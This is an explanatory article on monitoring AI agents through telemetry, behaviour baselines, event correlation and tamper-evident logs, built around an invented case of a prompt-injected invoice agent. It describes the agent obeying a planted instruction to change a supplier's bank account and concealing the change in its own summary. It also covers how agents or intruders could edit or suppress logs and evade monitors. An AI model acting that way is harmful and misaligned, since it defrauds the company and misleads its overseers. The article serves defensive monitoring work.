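# Monitoring AI agents with telemetry, behaviour baselines and event correlation

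## What it means to monitor an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing and calling tools to complete a task. Companies use agents to write and run code, manage cloud services and handle financial paperwork, and set up accounts and permissions for them much as they do for employees. Monitoring an agent's behaviour means recording what it does, comparing that with what it normally does or what its owner permits, and linking records from different parts of the system so that someone learns of problems early. Most of the methods come from computer security, where researchers have profiled users and programs since the 1980s.

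### What happens in a session

The company and figures in this example are invented. A large company uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent reads mail from suppliers, looks up each supplier and files a payment request. A session is everything an agent does on one task, from the request to the final result. This agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, with a median of 6 tool calls per session.

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program carries out the agent's actions. The program gives the backbone model (the language model that drives the agent) its standing instructions, the new message and a list of tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and some arguments, such as a supplier number. The program runs the tool, adds the response to the text the model has received so far, and calls the model again. A tool call is one such request to outside software, together with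 its arguments and the response. The loop ends when the model writes a final result instead of another request. In a typical invoice session, the agent fetches the message, opens the attached invoice, looks up the supplier, finds the purchase order, checks the invoice number against earlier payments and files the payment request.

The model chose that order itself. It picks each step based on the text it has been given, so a similar invoice might take five calls one day and eight the next. That text includes the supplier's email as well as the company's instructions. If an attached invoice contains a sentence telling the reader to replace the supplier's bank account number, the model may do so. This is usually called prompt injection, where the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction.

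### Why the dashboard can look healthy

Suppose the invoice agent acts on that sentence. It makes seven calls instead of six, and the extra one writes a thief's account number into the supplier register, so the payment request names that account. The agent has permission to edit the register because it sometimes corrects addresses. All seven calls return success codes, so the error rate is zero, and response times are normal.

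Conventional monitoring misses this because it checks whether the software ran, and the software did run. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, traces the problem to web engineering, where a monitoring system counts a request as a success if it returns HTTP 200 (the web's code for "OK") within an acceptable time. That code doesn't show whether the agent did the task correctly. Microsoft describes a case much like the poisoned invoice, in which health metrics "stay green" while untrusted outside content enters the context that an agent trusts.

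*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a measurement as blind to a class of failure if it returns a value indistinguishable from that of a healthy system and no other signal reveals the failure. The blindness is incidental if a suitable monitor could exist but nobody has installed it, and structural if no available signal would distinguish the failing system from a working one. The stolen payment is an incidental case, because the new account number appears in the arguments of a tool call, which a monitor could record. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. I would not rely heavily on that percentage, because incidents that reach courts, regulators or published postmortems may not resemble those that stay inside companies.

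In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in one live personal-assistant agent system, which had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news items, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received this analysis as a routine digest. Wu included only incidents that had a silent phase, so the study shows how such failures surface but does not measure how common they are.

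Regular behaviour isn't necessarily correct either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of 50 tasks. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a solution every time but never solved the problem. Those tasks accounted for 68% of its failed runs, and the corresponding share for Llama 4 was 80%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well fail less. But an agent that makes the same mistake in every session will look normal to a monitor that searches for unusual behaviour.

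### Anomalies, policy violations and threats

Catching an agent "misbehaving" can mean detecting an anomaly, a policy violation or a security threat. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the baseline, a model of the agent's normal behaviour that its owners learn from past sessions or declare in advance. A policy violation breaks a written rule. A security threat is activity that does harm or prepares for it, whether an outsider plants an instruction, an employee directs the agent to do harm, or the agent goes beyond its task. *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*, from the data-platform company Snowflake, calls misuse by an employee "user-directed misuse" and an agent going beyond its task "agent overreach".

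The poisoned invoice is all three at once. It is easy to construct sessions that are only one:

- **Anomaly only.** Two suppliers merge, and the new firm sends a whole quarter's invoices in one message. The agent makes 60 tool calls instead of 6. All the invoices are genuine and the agent follows every rule.
- **Policy violation only.** The company requires a purchase order for any invoice above €5,000. For one old and honest supplier the agent has skipped that check since its first day at work. The habit is part of the baseline, and nobody loses money.
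- **Threat only.** A fraudster registered as a supplier last year and now bills €400 a month for services that nobody ordered. The amounts fall below the purchase-order limit, and the sessions look like thousands of others.

Commercial products tend to bundle these targets. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that Google's Agent Anomaly Detection covers suspicious behaviour, policy violations, tool misuse and operational risks together. Bundling may be convenient for buyers, but each target needs different evidence. Finding an anomaly requires a record of past sessions, and finding a violation requires a rule precise enough for a program to check. Finding a threat requires knowing who asked for the action, whether they had the authority, and what resulted.

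Merging the three wastes reviewers' time. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports that the company's reviewers examined 610 internal sessions its detector had flagged for possible cyber misuse. Of these, 561 were authorised engineering and security work, 21 were confirmed detections, 2 were candidates and 26 needed more context. Checking permissions or troubleshooting a server can look much like an attack. Snowflake is reporting on its own product, though the figures are unflattering. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, likewise concedes that a deviation from a baseline may indicate misuse, a compromised agent, a configuration that has drifted, or a legitimate change in how people use the agent.

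### Where the method comes from

In a 1980 technical report, Anderson observed that one could detect intruders by looking for departures from a user's established patterns. Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model turned the idea into a general design. The system keeps a historical profile of each user, matches each new audit record with the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. It uses a separate set of rules to detect misuse, and so distinguishes unusual behaviour from forbidden behaviour.

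Denning profiled people, but Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) profiled programs in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, which is probably the closest precedent for agent monitoring. They recorded the short sequences of requests that UNIX programs make to the operating system, and presented evidence that these sequences distinguish normal from abnormal operation. They gathered normal behaviour both by exercising a program in as many ordinary ways as possible and by tracing it in live use. An agent's tool calls can be profiled in a similar way, with the large difference that an agent, unlike a UNIX program, does not follow fixed code.

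Companies then adopted these ideas through two categories of commercial product. Security information and event management (SIEM), named by analysts at the research firm Gartner in 2005, gathers logs from many machines in one place, converts them to a common format and links related events. A typical SIEM rule raises an alert after three failed logins from one host within a minute. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which Gartner named in 2015, adds learned profiles. *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) describes products that profile users, hosts, applications and data stores, and compare each one with its own past and with its peer group. For an agent, the peer group would be other agents with the same role. Many of these products give a risk score, usually from 0 to 100, instead of a yes-or-no alarm. By 2018 the leading SIEM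 vendors all offered some form of behaviour analytics, and the two categories were merging.

The Gartner guide also contains two warnings that apply to agents. First, if a user or peer group is already behaving badly when profiling starts, continuing that behaviour will never register as anomalous, as with the skipped purchase-order check. Second, developers and privileged users behave so irregularly that they are much harder to profile. A general-purpose agent with many tools resembles a developer more than a clerk. The invoice agent is far easier to profile because it does one job and produces 10,000 sessions a day to learn from.

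### Which assumptions fail for agents

Products designed around employees rely on regularities that agents lack. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security officer at the analytics vendor Exabeam, lists several. Employees keep roughly predictable hours, but an agent may legitimately run all night, so activity at 3 a.m. is not suspicious in itself. An agent can contact dozens of services within seconds in one workflow, which would look like an attack if it came from a human account. An agent's behaviour can also change whenever its owner widens its permissions or gives it new work. A lasting change of this kind in behaviour or workload is called drift.

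Hunt still counts "operating at unusual times" among the warning signs. The two positions are compatible if each agent is compared with its own history. The invoice agent will regularly run at night to process invoices from suppliers in Asia, but an agent that has only ever run a Monday report is worth investigating if it runs on a Saturday.

A deeper assumption is that the analyst can tell who acted. When an employee's account opens a file, the analyst at least knows whose account it was, but an agent may act on someone else's behalf, with that person's permissions, and exist for less than a minute. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) relays a software company security chief's example of AI activity that lasted just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, a team may have the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced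 it. Systems of several agents fit the older model even less well. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue that most existing security frameworks assume a fixed order of operations, clear trust boundaries, no memory between requests and recognisable hostile inputs, and that none of these assumptions holds once agents share memory and delegate work to one another.

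It is hard to say how well companies monitor agents, because survey respondents rated their own organisations and gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly half rated their organisation not at all effective at maintaining baselines for agents, as Help Net Security reports, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. Yet 87% said behavioural baselining in general was mostly or fully in operation, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*. About 72% thought their organisations were better prepared to spot unusual behaviour in non-human accounts than in people, although only around half kept baselines for agents and 76% kept them for user sign-ins.

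### The pipeline, once through

Microsoft advises companies to trace each request end to end, standardise the records with OpenTelemetry (an open standard for such data), establish what is normal and alert on deviations. Linking related events adds a fifth step to this pipeline, but the poisoned invoice can pass through all five.

As the agent works, its software emits telemetry, which is a record of the software's own activity. Each tool call produces a span, which records one timed operation, and the spans of one session form a tree called a trace. Metadata gives the operation, its time and its duration, while content is the text of prompts, arguments and responses. Metadata alone doesn't distinguish a changed bank account from a corrected address, because both are recorded as "update supplier".

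A central store collects the agent's traces and the logs of the mail server, the supplier register and the payment system. It aligns their timestamps and formats, and keeps the identifiers that link a payment request to the session that filed it.

Compared with the baseline, the session's seven tool calls are normal, but it includes an update to a supplier record, which the agent makes in only one session out of 500. At 10,000 sessions a day, this check produces about 20 candidates for review, nearly all of them harmless address corrections.

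**Event correlation** links records from different components or times so that they can be judged together. The mail log shows that the message came from a domain that had never sent the company mail before. In the register, three other suppliers' bank details were changed to the same account within the hour, each in a separate session of the agent. The company's rules require a phone call before any change of bank details, but no call is recorded. An innocent explanation is possible for any one of these facts but unlikely for all of them together.

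The system combines the evidence into a score and, above some threshold, alerts a person, who can hold the four payments. The alert's content matters nearly as much as its timing. A record can show that an agent opened a file, as Help Net Security notes, but a reviewer needs to know the agent's assignment to tell whether it had a reason to. In the Abnormal AI survey, just over half of respondents said they typically need at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly of any kind. A team that spends this long on each case can handle only a few false alerts.

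### Four measures of a detector

Suppose one day's 10,000 sessions include 100 bad ones that testers planted. A detector flags 80 of the bad sessions and 99 of the 9,900 good ones.

| Measure | Plain meaning | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of bad sessions that the detector flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of good sessions that it flags | 99 of 9,900, or 1% |
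| Precision | share of flagged sessions that are bad | 80 of 179, or about 45% |

The person who answers the alerts experiences precision, and precision falls as attacks become rarer even if the other two figures stay put.

All three depend on where the team sets the threshold, but the fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad session above a random good one, with a tie counting as half. The test above contains 990,000 pairs of one bad and one good session. If the bad session has the higher score in 940,500 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC means the detector ranks sessions well, but it does not measure how many alerts a team should expect on a given day.

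Published results often include only some of these numbers. Snowflake's review implies a precision of about 3.4% if only the 21 confirmed cases count as bad. Recall cannot be calculated from the review because it also depends on how many bad sessions the detector failed to flag.

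## What an agent should record

A detector can use only what the software around an agent has recorded. In the poisoned invoice session, for example, a setting that a developer probably chose months earlier determines whether anyone can later find the thief's account number. Most useful fields are easy to record, but those that name people or contain text are harder because they raise questions of privacy and access.

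### The fields and the questions they answer

The list below is based on the questions a reviewer will ask when a session looks wrong. The unit in the fourth row is the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word.

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Identity of the agent, the user and whoever delegated the task | Who acted, and on whose authority? |
| Session identifier and parent identifier | Which task does this step belong to, and which step started it? |
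| Version of the model and of the prompt (here, the agent's standing instructions) | Which configuration produced this behaviour? |
| Each model call, with token counts | How often did the model choose a step, and how much text did it read and write? |
| Each tool call, with arguments, response and outcome | What did the agent request, what came back, and what changed? |
| Data retrieved | Which documents could have influenced later steps? |
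| Memory reads and writes | Did an earlier session influence this one? |
| Hand-offs to other agents | Who did the work after the agent delegated it? |
| Approvals and refusals | Did a person agree to the action, and what did the agent attempt without success? |
| Changes of deployment | Did the owner change the agent shortly before its behaviour changed? |

The identities in the first row often differ. Suppose a clerk asks a general office assistant to get an invoice paid, and the assistant passes the task to the invoice agent. The invoice agent edits the supplier register under its own account, so only that account appears in the register's log. A reviewer also needs the names of the clerk and the assistant to decide whether the edit was legitimate. If a supplier's email started the session, no employee requested it, and the record should show that explicitly, because an empty field could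 also mean that the software failed to pass the name along.

A record of a tool call's outcome should include the old and new values of any edited field, because a success code in the tool's response doesn't show what changed. Recording the old value also lets the company restore it.

For an approval, the record should name the approver and keep the exact arguments that the approver saw. If a manager approves a payment of €900 and the agent then files one for €9,000, a record that says only "approved" makes the larger payment look authorised. The record should also include refusals, which are easy to forget because they don't change the register or the payment system. The model may decline a request, a tool may deny permission, or a person may reject a proposed action. A reviewer would want to know, for example, that the invoice agent had tried five times to open the payroll file.

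When an agent keeps notes between sessions, each memory read should carry an identifier that leads back to the original write. An instruction hidden in Monday's invoice can enter the agent's notes and take effect on Thursday, when the agent reads a clean invoice. Without the identifier, Thursday's session looks inexplicable. Deployment changes, such as a new model, prompt, tool or permission, happen outside any session, so the team has to log them as separate, timestamped events.

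### One invoice session as a tree

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields in telemetry. They let a monitoring product read records from different agent software without a separate translation for each. The conventions for generative AI define a type of span for each kind of operation. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the `invoke_agent` span, which covers a run of the agent. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate types for model calls (operation name `chat`), document searches (`retrieval`) and tool calls (`execute_tool`).

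A typical invoice session produces the following tree. The token counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

```
invoke_agent invoice-agent
├─ chat model-a                          2,100 in    40 out
├─ execute_tool fetch_message
├─ chat model-a                          2,540 in    40 out
├─ execute_tool open_attachment
├─ chat model-a                          3,480 in    40 out
├─ execute_tool look_up_supplier
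├─ chat model-a                          3,720 in    40 out
├─ execute_tool find_purchase_order
├─ chat model-a                          4,060 in    40 out
├─ execute_tool check_earlier_payments
├─ chat model-a                          4,200 in    80 out
├─ execute_tool file_payment_request
└─ chat model-a                          4,340 in   120 out
```

A typical session produces 14 spans: 1 agent invocation, 7 model calls and 6 tool calls. The model runs once before each tool call and once more to write the final result. The other 13 spans record the `invoke_agent` span's identifier as their parent, and their start times show the order of the calls. At 10,000 such sessions a day, the agent would produce 140,000 spans.

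Counting the calls in the tree is a simple way to check for missing spans. In a simple loop like this one, the number of model calls is always one more than the number of tool calls, though this rule fails for agents that request several tools in one model call. The poisoned session has 7 tool calls, so it should have 8 model calls and 16 spans. If a session has 8 model calls and only 6 tool calls, a tool probably ran without leaving a span. Such gaps are likely because application code often runs tools directly, where automatic recording may miss them. OpenTelemetry asks developers to add spans for those tools by hand.

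Reviewers can use token counts to spot unusual inputs as well as to track cost. Input rises from 2,540 tokens in the second model call to 3,480 in the third. The model wrote 40 of the new tokens, so the attachment added the other 900. If a supplier's invoices normally add about 900 tokens and one adds 9,000, a reviewer can notice the difference without reading the invoice. The poisoned invoice would pass this check, since a single planted sentence might add only 30 tokens.

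### What each span contains

The conventions give every attribute (a named field on a span) a requirement level. "Required" attributes must always be present, "conditionally required" ones must be present in stated circumstances, and "recommended" ones should normally be present. "Opt-in" attributes appear only if someone turns them on. The table groups the main attributes by whether they are opt-in.

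| Operation | Recorded without opting in, where available | Recorded only after opting in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; token counts | standing instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `chat` | model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason for stopping | standing instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `retrieval` | identifier of the data source | search text, documents returned |
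| `execute_tool` | tool name and type, call identifier, error type | arguments, result |

The conventions have separate fields for the model that the program requested and the model that answered, which helps when a provider serves a different version under a familiar name. A tool call's identifier also appears in the model's messages, so an investigator with access to both the span and the messages can compare what the model requested with what the program ran. A span has an error type only if its operation ended in an error, so the span for the thief's successful edit would have none.

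The conversation identifier in the conventions serves as the session identifier. Recording software should fill it in when it is readily available, and application developers may add it themselves. The invoice agent starts work when mail arrives, and its framework may have no concept of a conversation, so the company would probably have to create the identifier.

When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's `invoke_agent` span appears as a child of the first's. OpenTelemetry marks the child span `CLIENT` if the second agent is a remote service and `INTERNAL` if it runs in the same process. The span's parent identifier shows which agent delegated the work, but not whose authority that agent passed on.

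The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, but none for the user, the person who delegated the task, or an approval. It also has a field for a prompt's name but not its version. A team has to take the missing fields from elsewhere in OpenTelemetry or define its own, and fields it defines itself lose much of the benefit of a shared standard.

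The fields for recording memory operations are only partly standardised. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) lists memory operations, and a `plan` operation for agents, among those the current conventions define. Documentation from the vendor Latitude describes fields for the search text, the number of records affected and the records themselves. An add-on proposed by the GitHub contributor nagkumar91 records operations in the memory library Mem0, but it uses the same span name, `update_memory`, for adding a memory and changing one. Someone investigating Monday's planted note could not tell from the span name alone whether the agent had created a note or overwritten an old one.

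### Tools behind the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to separate programs, called servers, that offer tools and data. Suppose an agent updates a supplier register that another department runs behind an MCP server. The agent's software records the request, and the server records a change to its database. If the two records share no identifier, an investigator has to match them by time, which becomes unreliable when several sessions are editing the register at once.

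Software in general solves this by passing on a trace context, a short piece of data that identifies the trace and the calling span. Web services usually send it in the headers of an HTTP request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can also run over a program's standard input and output, which have no such headers, so the context travels inside the MCP message, in a field called `_meta`. MCP has adopted this convention in a finalised proposal. According to the proposal, the protocol's C# software kit and other implementations already worked this way. The vendor OpenObserve points out that the same method therefore works over both HTTP and standard input and output. The Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) uses the same field to link requests on both sides into a single trace.

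OpenTelemetry's *MCP* defines attributes whose names begin with `mcp`, including the method the client called, the protocol version and the address of any resource, such as a file or database table. The tool's name stays in the general field `gen_ai.tool.name`, so monitoring rules written for ordinary tool calls can still find it when an MCP server provides the tool. OpenObserve warns against inventing `mcp.tool.name`, which the conventions do not contain.

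If all six tools in the typical invoice session sat behind MCP servers, and each server added one span per call, the tree would grow from 14 spans to 20. This assumes the agent's software creates only one span per call, but the agent framework and the MCP software can each create one for the same call. A team that runs both should check for duplicates, because they would raise a baseline's count of tool calls from 6 to 12. A server belonging to an outside company may also record no spans or not share them, which leaves the client's span as the only evidence of what the agent requested.

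### Why content is off by default

OpenTelemetry says that recording software "SHOULD NOT" capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, but should let users opt in. Its reasons are the cost of storing large amounts of text, legal requirements, and the need for different access rules for operational data and user data. For example, an engineer investigating why an agent is slow does not need access to suppliers' mail.

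The conventions describe three ways to handle messages and instructions. The first, which is the default, is not to record them. The second is to record them directly on the spans, which suits test environments and systems with manageable volumes and suitably protected storage. The third, recommended for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, is to store them elsewhere and put a reference on the span, so that reading them requires separate permission.

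Tool arguments and results are also opt-in, and this default conflicts with security. A company could fill in every standard field that isn't opt-in and still have only a span called `execute_tool update_supplier`, without the account number.

Teams can record selected details without keeping the full text. The invoice company could record which field of the supplier register changed, plus a keyed hash (a fingerprint computed with a secret key) of any new account number. The same number always gives the same hash, so a reviewer would see that four suppliers had suddenly acquired the same bank account, without the number being stored in the telemetry. The company would have to add both fields to the telemetry itself.

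Recording full messages stores a lot of repeated text, because each model call receives the whole history again. The seven calls in the example total 24,440 input tokens, but the last call's input of 4,340 tokens contains everything in the earlier ones. Saving only the last input would cut the stored input text by about 82%. This works if the program never shortens or summarises the history. If a session crashes or is interrupted before its last call, the most recent available input needs to be saved instead.

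### What an investigator loses when a field is missing

An agent should record parent identifiers as well as session identifiers. If a session takes one minute and 10,000 sessions are spread evenly over a day, about seven are in progress at any moment, and their spans reach the store interleaved. Session identifiers are enough to separate them, but not to show which agent made each tool call when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the invoice agent passes foreign invoices to a second agent that converts currencies, and both can edit the supplier register. Without parent identifiers, their tool calls form one flat list, and either agent could have made the harmful edit. The investigator then doesn't know which agent to switch off, or which one read the planted sentence. If the first agent also fails to pass on the trace context, the second agent's work will appear as an unrelated trace,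 and the original session will seem to end at the hand-off.

An agent should record the identity of the user it is acting for. Without it, the register might show only that the invoice agent changed a bank account. Perhaps a supplier's attachment told it to, or perhaps a clerk did so to commit fraud, but the tool call is identical in both cases. An investigator might be able to trace the instruction from the messages, but not from metadata alone. The company also can't check whether the user was allowed to request the change, since it knows only that the agent was allowed to make it. Patterns across sessions are hidden too, because if one clerk were behind six suspicious edits in a month, all six would appear under the agent's name.

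**The arguments.** If the agent records the arguments, a simple rule can discard updates to supplier records that change only an address. Otherwise, someone has to check the register for each of the day's 20 or so updates and work out what changed, which takes more than three hours a day at ten minutes each. This check also fails if the register keeps only current values, because the reviewer can't tell whether an account number is new.

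The arguments still don't show why the agent acted. The planted sentence reached the model in the response to an earlier call, `open_attachment`. If the company keeps arguments but discards responses, it can detect and reverse the theft but may not learn that the attachment caused it. Another invoice with the same sentence could then lead to another theft.

### Whether the conventions are stable

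OpenTelemetry marks an attribute as "stable" when developers can rely on its name and meaning, and as "Development" while both may still change. Secondary sites disagree about which label applies to agent attributes. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Shah, 2026) reports that the project released a stable specification in June 2026, but OpenTelemetry's own pages do not support this.

In a copy from April 2026, both pages of span definitions have the status Development, as does every attribute on them that begins with `gen_ai`. The only stable attributes in their tables are general ones such as the error type and the server address, which may explain some of the confusion. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found the same status in May and no public timetable for changing it. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the generative AI and MCP conventions on 5 May, and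 moved the definitions there in June with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice at the old location, the project no longer maintains that page. The old attribute list now marks each entry as moved and none as stable.

Wang, who writes for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that as of 21 August the new repository was still labelled Development and had no official release. He adds that the old definitions are deprecated only because they moved, not because OpenTelemetry is abandoning them. Shah's sample code also weakens his account, since it uses two attributes that OpenTelemetry lists as deprecated: `gen_ai.system`, replaced by `gen_ai.provider.name`, and `gen_ai.prompt`, which was removed.

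The unstable names can cause missed detections. According to Greptime's version history, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, and the next four versions added or changed tool-call details, MCP, retrieval and the naming of tool spans. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing recording software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names until a user sets an option to change them. Two agents in one company can therefore use different names for the same thing, and a rule that searches for one name will silently skip the other agent. A team can adopt the conventions now, but it should store the version with each record and translate old names before comparing sessions.

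### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they choose a tool or give an answer. If the provider makes this text available, a team can record it with other content. The OpenTelemetry attribute list includes a count of reasoning tokens but no separate field for the reasoning text. Wang cautions that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, even when the trace looks complete.

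The reasoning text can save an investigator a lot of time. If the model wrote "the invoice says the supplier has a new bank account, so I will update the register" just before the edit, the investigator knows which document to open. The text may also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, or an attempt that the model considered and dropped, neither of which produces a tool call. If the edit was a harmless address correction, the text may explain it well enough for a reviewer to close the case in a minute.

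A model's written reasoning can omit or misstate what led to an action, so it is best treated as an optional record that a team cannot rely on alone. If the reasoning mentions only an address but the action's arguments contain a new account number, the arguments are the record of what happened, and the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

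## Where records are captured and whether they can be trusted

When the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank account, software in at least four places could record the change. Each record would contain different details, and a different set of people could alter each one, so an investigator needs to know what each record leaves out and whether the thief could have edited it.

### Four places to record an agent

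The agent's framework, the program that runs the loop, produces the spans described above. A company can also place a gateway, a server that forwards requests and can record them, in front of the model or the tools. The operating system and the network can record what the agent's machine does, whatever software runs on it.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter its records |
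|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | Order of steps, tool calls with arguments and responses, memory, hand-offs | What a program does after the agent starts it; code that bypasses the framework | Developers, and an agent that can run code on the same machine |
| Gateway in front of the model | Text sent to the model, its replies, the tool calls it requests | Whether a requested tool ran, and what it changed | Gateway administrators |
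| Gateway in front of the tools | Requests as the tools receive them, responses, refusals | Why the agent made a request; tools it reaches by another route | Gateway administrators |
| Operating system or network | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The purpose of an action; encrypted text, without special tools; work on other companies' servers | Administrators of the machine or network, and intruders with the same rights |

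For the poisoned invoice, the gateway in front of the tools has the most direct evidence of the theft, because it receives the request with the new account number. The gateway in front of the model receives the planted sentence as part of the model's input. The framework could record both. The operating system would probably show only an encrypted connection to the supplier register, much like those in any other session.

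For a coding agent, operating system records matter far more, because the framework may record only a successful call to a tool that runs scripts, while the script opens a password file and sends it to a stranger. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSight* that a single shell command can escape monitoring inside the framework, while monitoring only the operating system misses the instructions that would explain the command.

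A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If the invoice agent's machine can also reach the supplier register directly, a careless developer or an intruder can bypass the gateway without breaking anything. The company has to block the direct route, for example by making the register accept connections only from the gateway. The company can't install a gateway inside another company. In the opinion piece *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out that the records of one bank's agents may be spread across several organisations that do not share them.

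### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent usually ends a session with a short message about what it did. The invoice agent might write, "I filed the payment request and made no other changes." A busy reviewer may want to start with this message because it is much easier to read than 16 spans.

But the model generates that message from the text it has received, including the thief's planted sentence, and not from a log. If the thief added "do not mention this change", the planted text could influence both the action and the model's account of it. The account can also be wrong without an attacker. In a long session, the framework may have shortened the history to save space, so the early steps may be missing from the model's input when it writes the account.

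Nguyen and colleagues list attacks that change which tools an agent uses but leave its final answer harmless, so a filter that checks only answers would miss them. The list is fairly weak evidence because they drafted it with generative AI and had an expert review it. It shows that specialists consider such attacks plausible, but it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their actions.

The same problem affects any log that the agent writes by calling a logging tool, because the log has no entry if the model doesn't make the call. A framework that records each tool call automatically is better, since the model can't skip the recording. Its records are still vulnerable if the agent can run arbitrary code on the same machine, because that code could edit the log file or stop the recording program. The invoice agent can't run arbitrary code, but many coding agents can. Their owners can reduce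 the risk by running the recorder under a separate account and sending each record to another machine within seconds.

### How a chain of events reveals tampering

Sending records to a central store protects them from the agent but not from a person who can edit that store. Tamper evidence adds information to each record that an editor cannot easily fake, which makes such edits detectable but doesn't prevent them.

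*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that does this for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its only author works for the vendor CyberSecAI. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027. The draft is useful as a worked example of such a format, but it is not evidence that the industry has agreed on one.

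In this format, the edit to the supplier register might look like the event below. The example leaves out the protocol version and the event's random identifier, and replaces the account number with a keyed hash.

```
{
  "agentId": "agent:invoice-01",
  "hostRuntimeId": "host:finance-3",
  "ts": 1790000000,
  "seq": 5012,
  "prevHash": "9c41...",
  "type": "tool.call",
  "category": "tool",
  "payload": {
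    "toolName": "update_supplier",
    "toolArgs": {"supplier": "S-218", "account": "hash:77e0..."},
    "outcome": "allowed"
  }
}
```

Three parts of the format protect the event:

1. **Sequence number (`seq`).** The recording software numbers the agent's events in order. The event before this one is 5011 and the next is 5013, so a missing number reveals a gap.
2. **Hash of the previous event (`prevHash`).** This fingerprint needs no secret key, and changing even one character of an event produces a different one. Event 5012 contains the hash of event 5011, and event 5013 contains the hash of event 5012, so the events form a chain. The first event has no predecessor and carries 64 zeros instead.
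3. **Signature.** The software signs each event with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the April version of the draft, Sharif defines the signed text as the timestamp, the sequence number, the identifiers of the agent and its host, and a hash of the whole event. The host is the environment in which the agent runs.

Sequence numbers, hashes and signatures are each insufficient alone. Someone with access to the store could renumber events to close a gap, or change one event and recalculate every later hash. Signatures prevent both, because the editor would need the private key. But signatures alone wouldn't reveal a deletion, because every remaining event would still have a valid one.

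A server called the collector receives the events and checks their signatures. Suppose the thief has an accomplice who can edit the store but doesn't have the private key. The accomplice wants to hide event 5012:

| What the accomplice does | What a check of the store finds |
|---|---|
| Deletes event 5012 | The numbers jump from 5011 to 5013, and the hash in 5013 does not match event 5011 |
| Deletes it and renumbers 5013 as 5012 | The signature on the renumbered event is invalid |
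| Keeps it but changes the account | The signature on 5012 is invalid |
| Steals the private key, deletes the event, then renumbers and re-signs all later ones | Nothing, unless another system kept a copy of the original events or their hashes |

If someone deletes the newest event, the gap doesn't show until another event is recorded. The invoice agent produces 140,000 spans a day, or one every 0.6 seconds on average, so if each span becomes an event, the next one will usually reveal the deletion almost at once. If an agent runs only on Mondays, the deletion could go unnoticed for a week. A company can reduce this risk by regularly copying the latest sequence number and hash to a system that the store's administrators can't edit.

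The chain also complicates ordinary operation. The invoice agent has about seven sessions in progress at any moment, and the draft uses one sequence of event numbers for each agent, not for each session. If two machines run the same agent and number its events independently, they produce duplicate numbers that look like tampering. The company must either assign numbers in one place or give each copy of the agent its own identity.

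Sharif recommends rejecting any event whose timestamp differs from the current time by more than 300 seconds, to stop attackers from resubmitting old events. Genuine events delayed by a ten-minute network failure would also be rejected, so the draft allows an explicit procedure for loading them later.

### What the chain cannot reveal

The recording software assigns a number only when it creates an event. If a program uses the agent's credentials to edit the supplier register and the software creates no event, events 5011 and 5012 will record the actions before and after the edit. The numbering will have no gap, and every hash and signature will be valid. The draft claims to address suppression of events on the host, in transit and at the collector, but on the host it does so only for events that the software has already numbered.

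Signing also does not prevent false events. An intruder who controls the host and can use its signing key could change the bank account but record an address correction. The collector would accept this event, because a signature shows which key signed the text, not whether the text is true.

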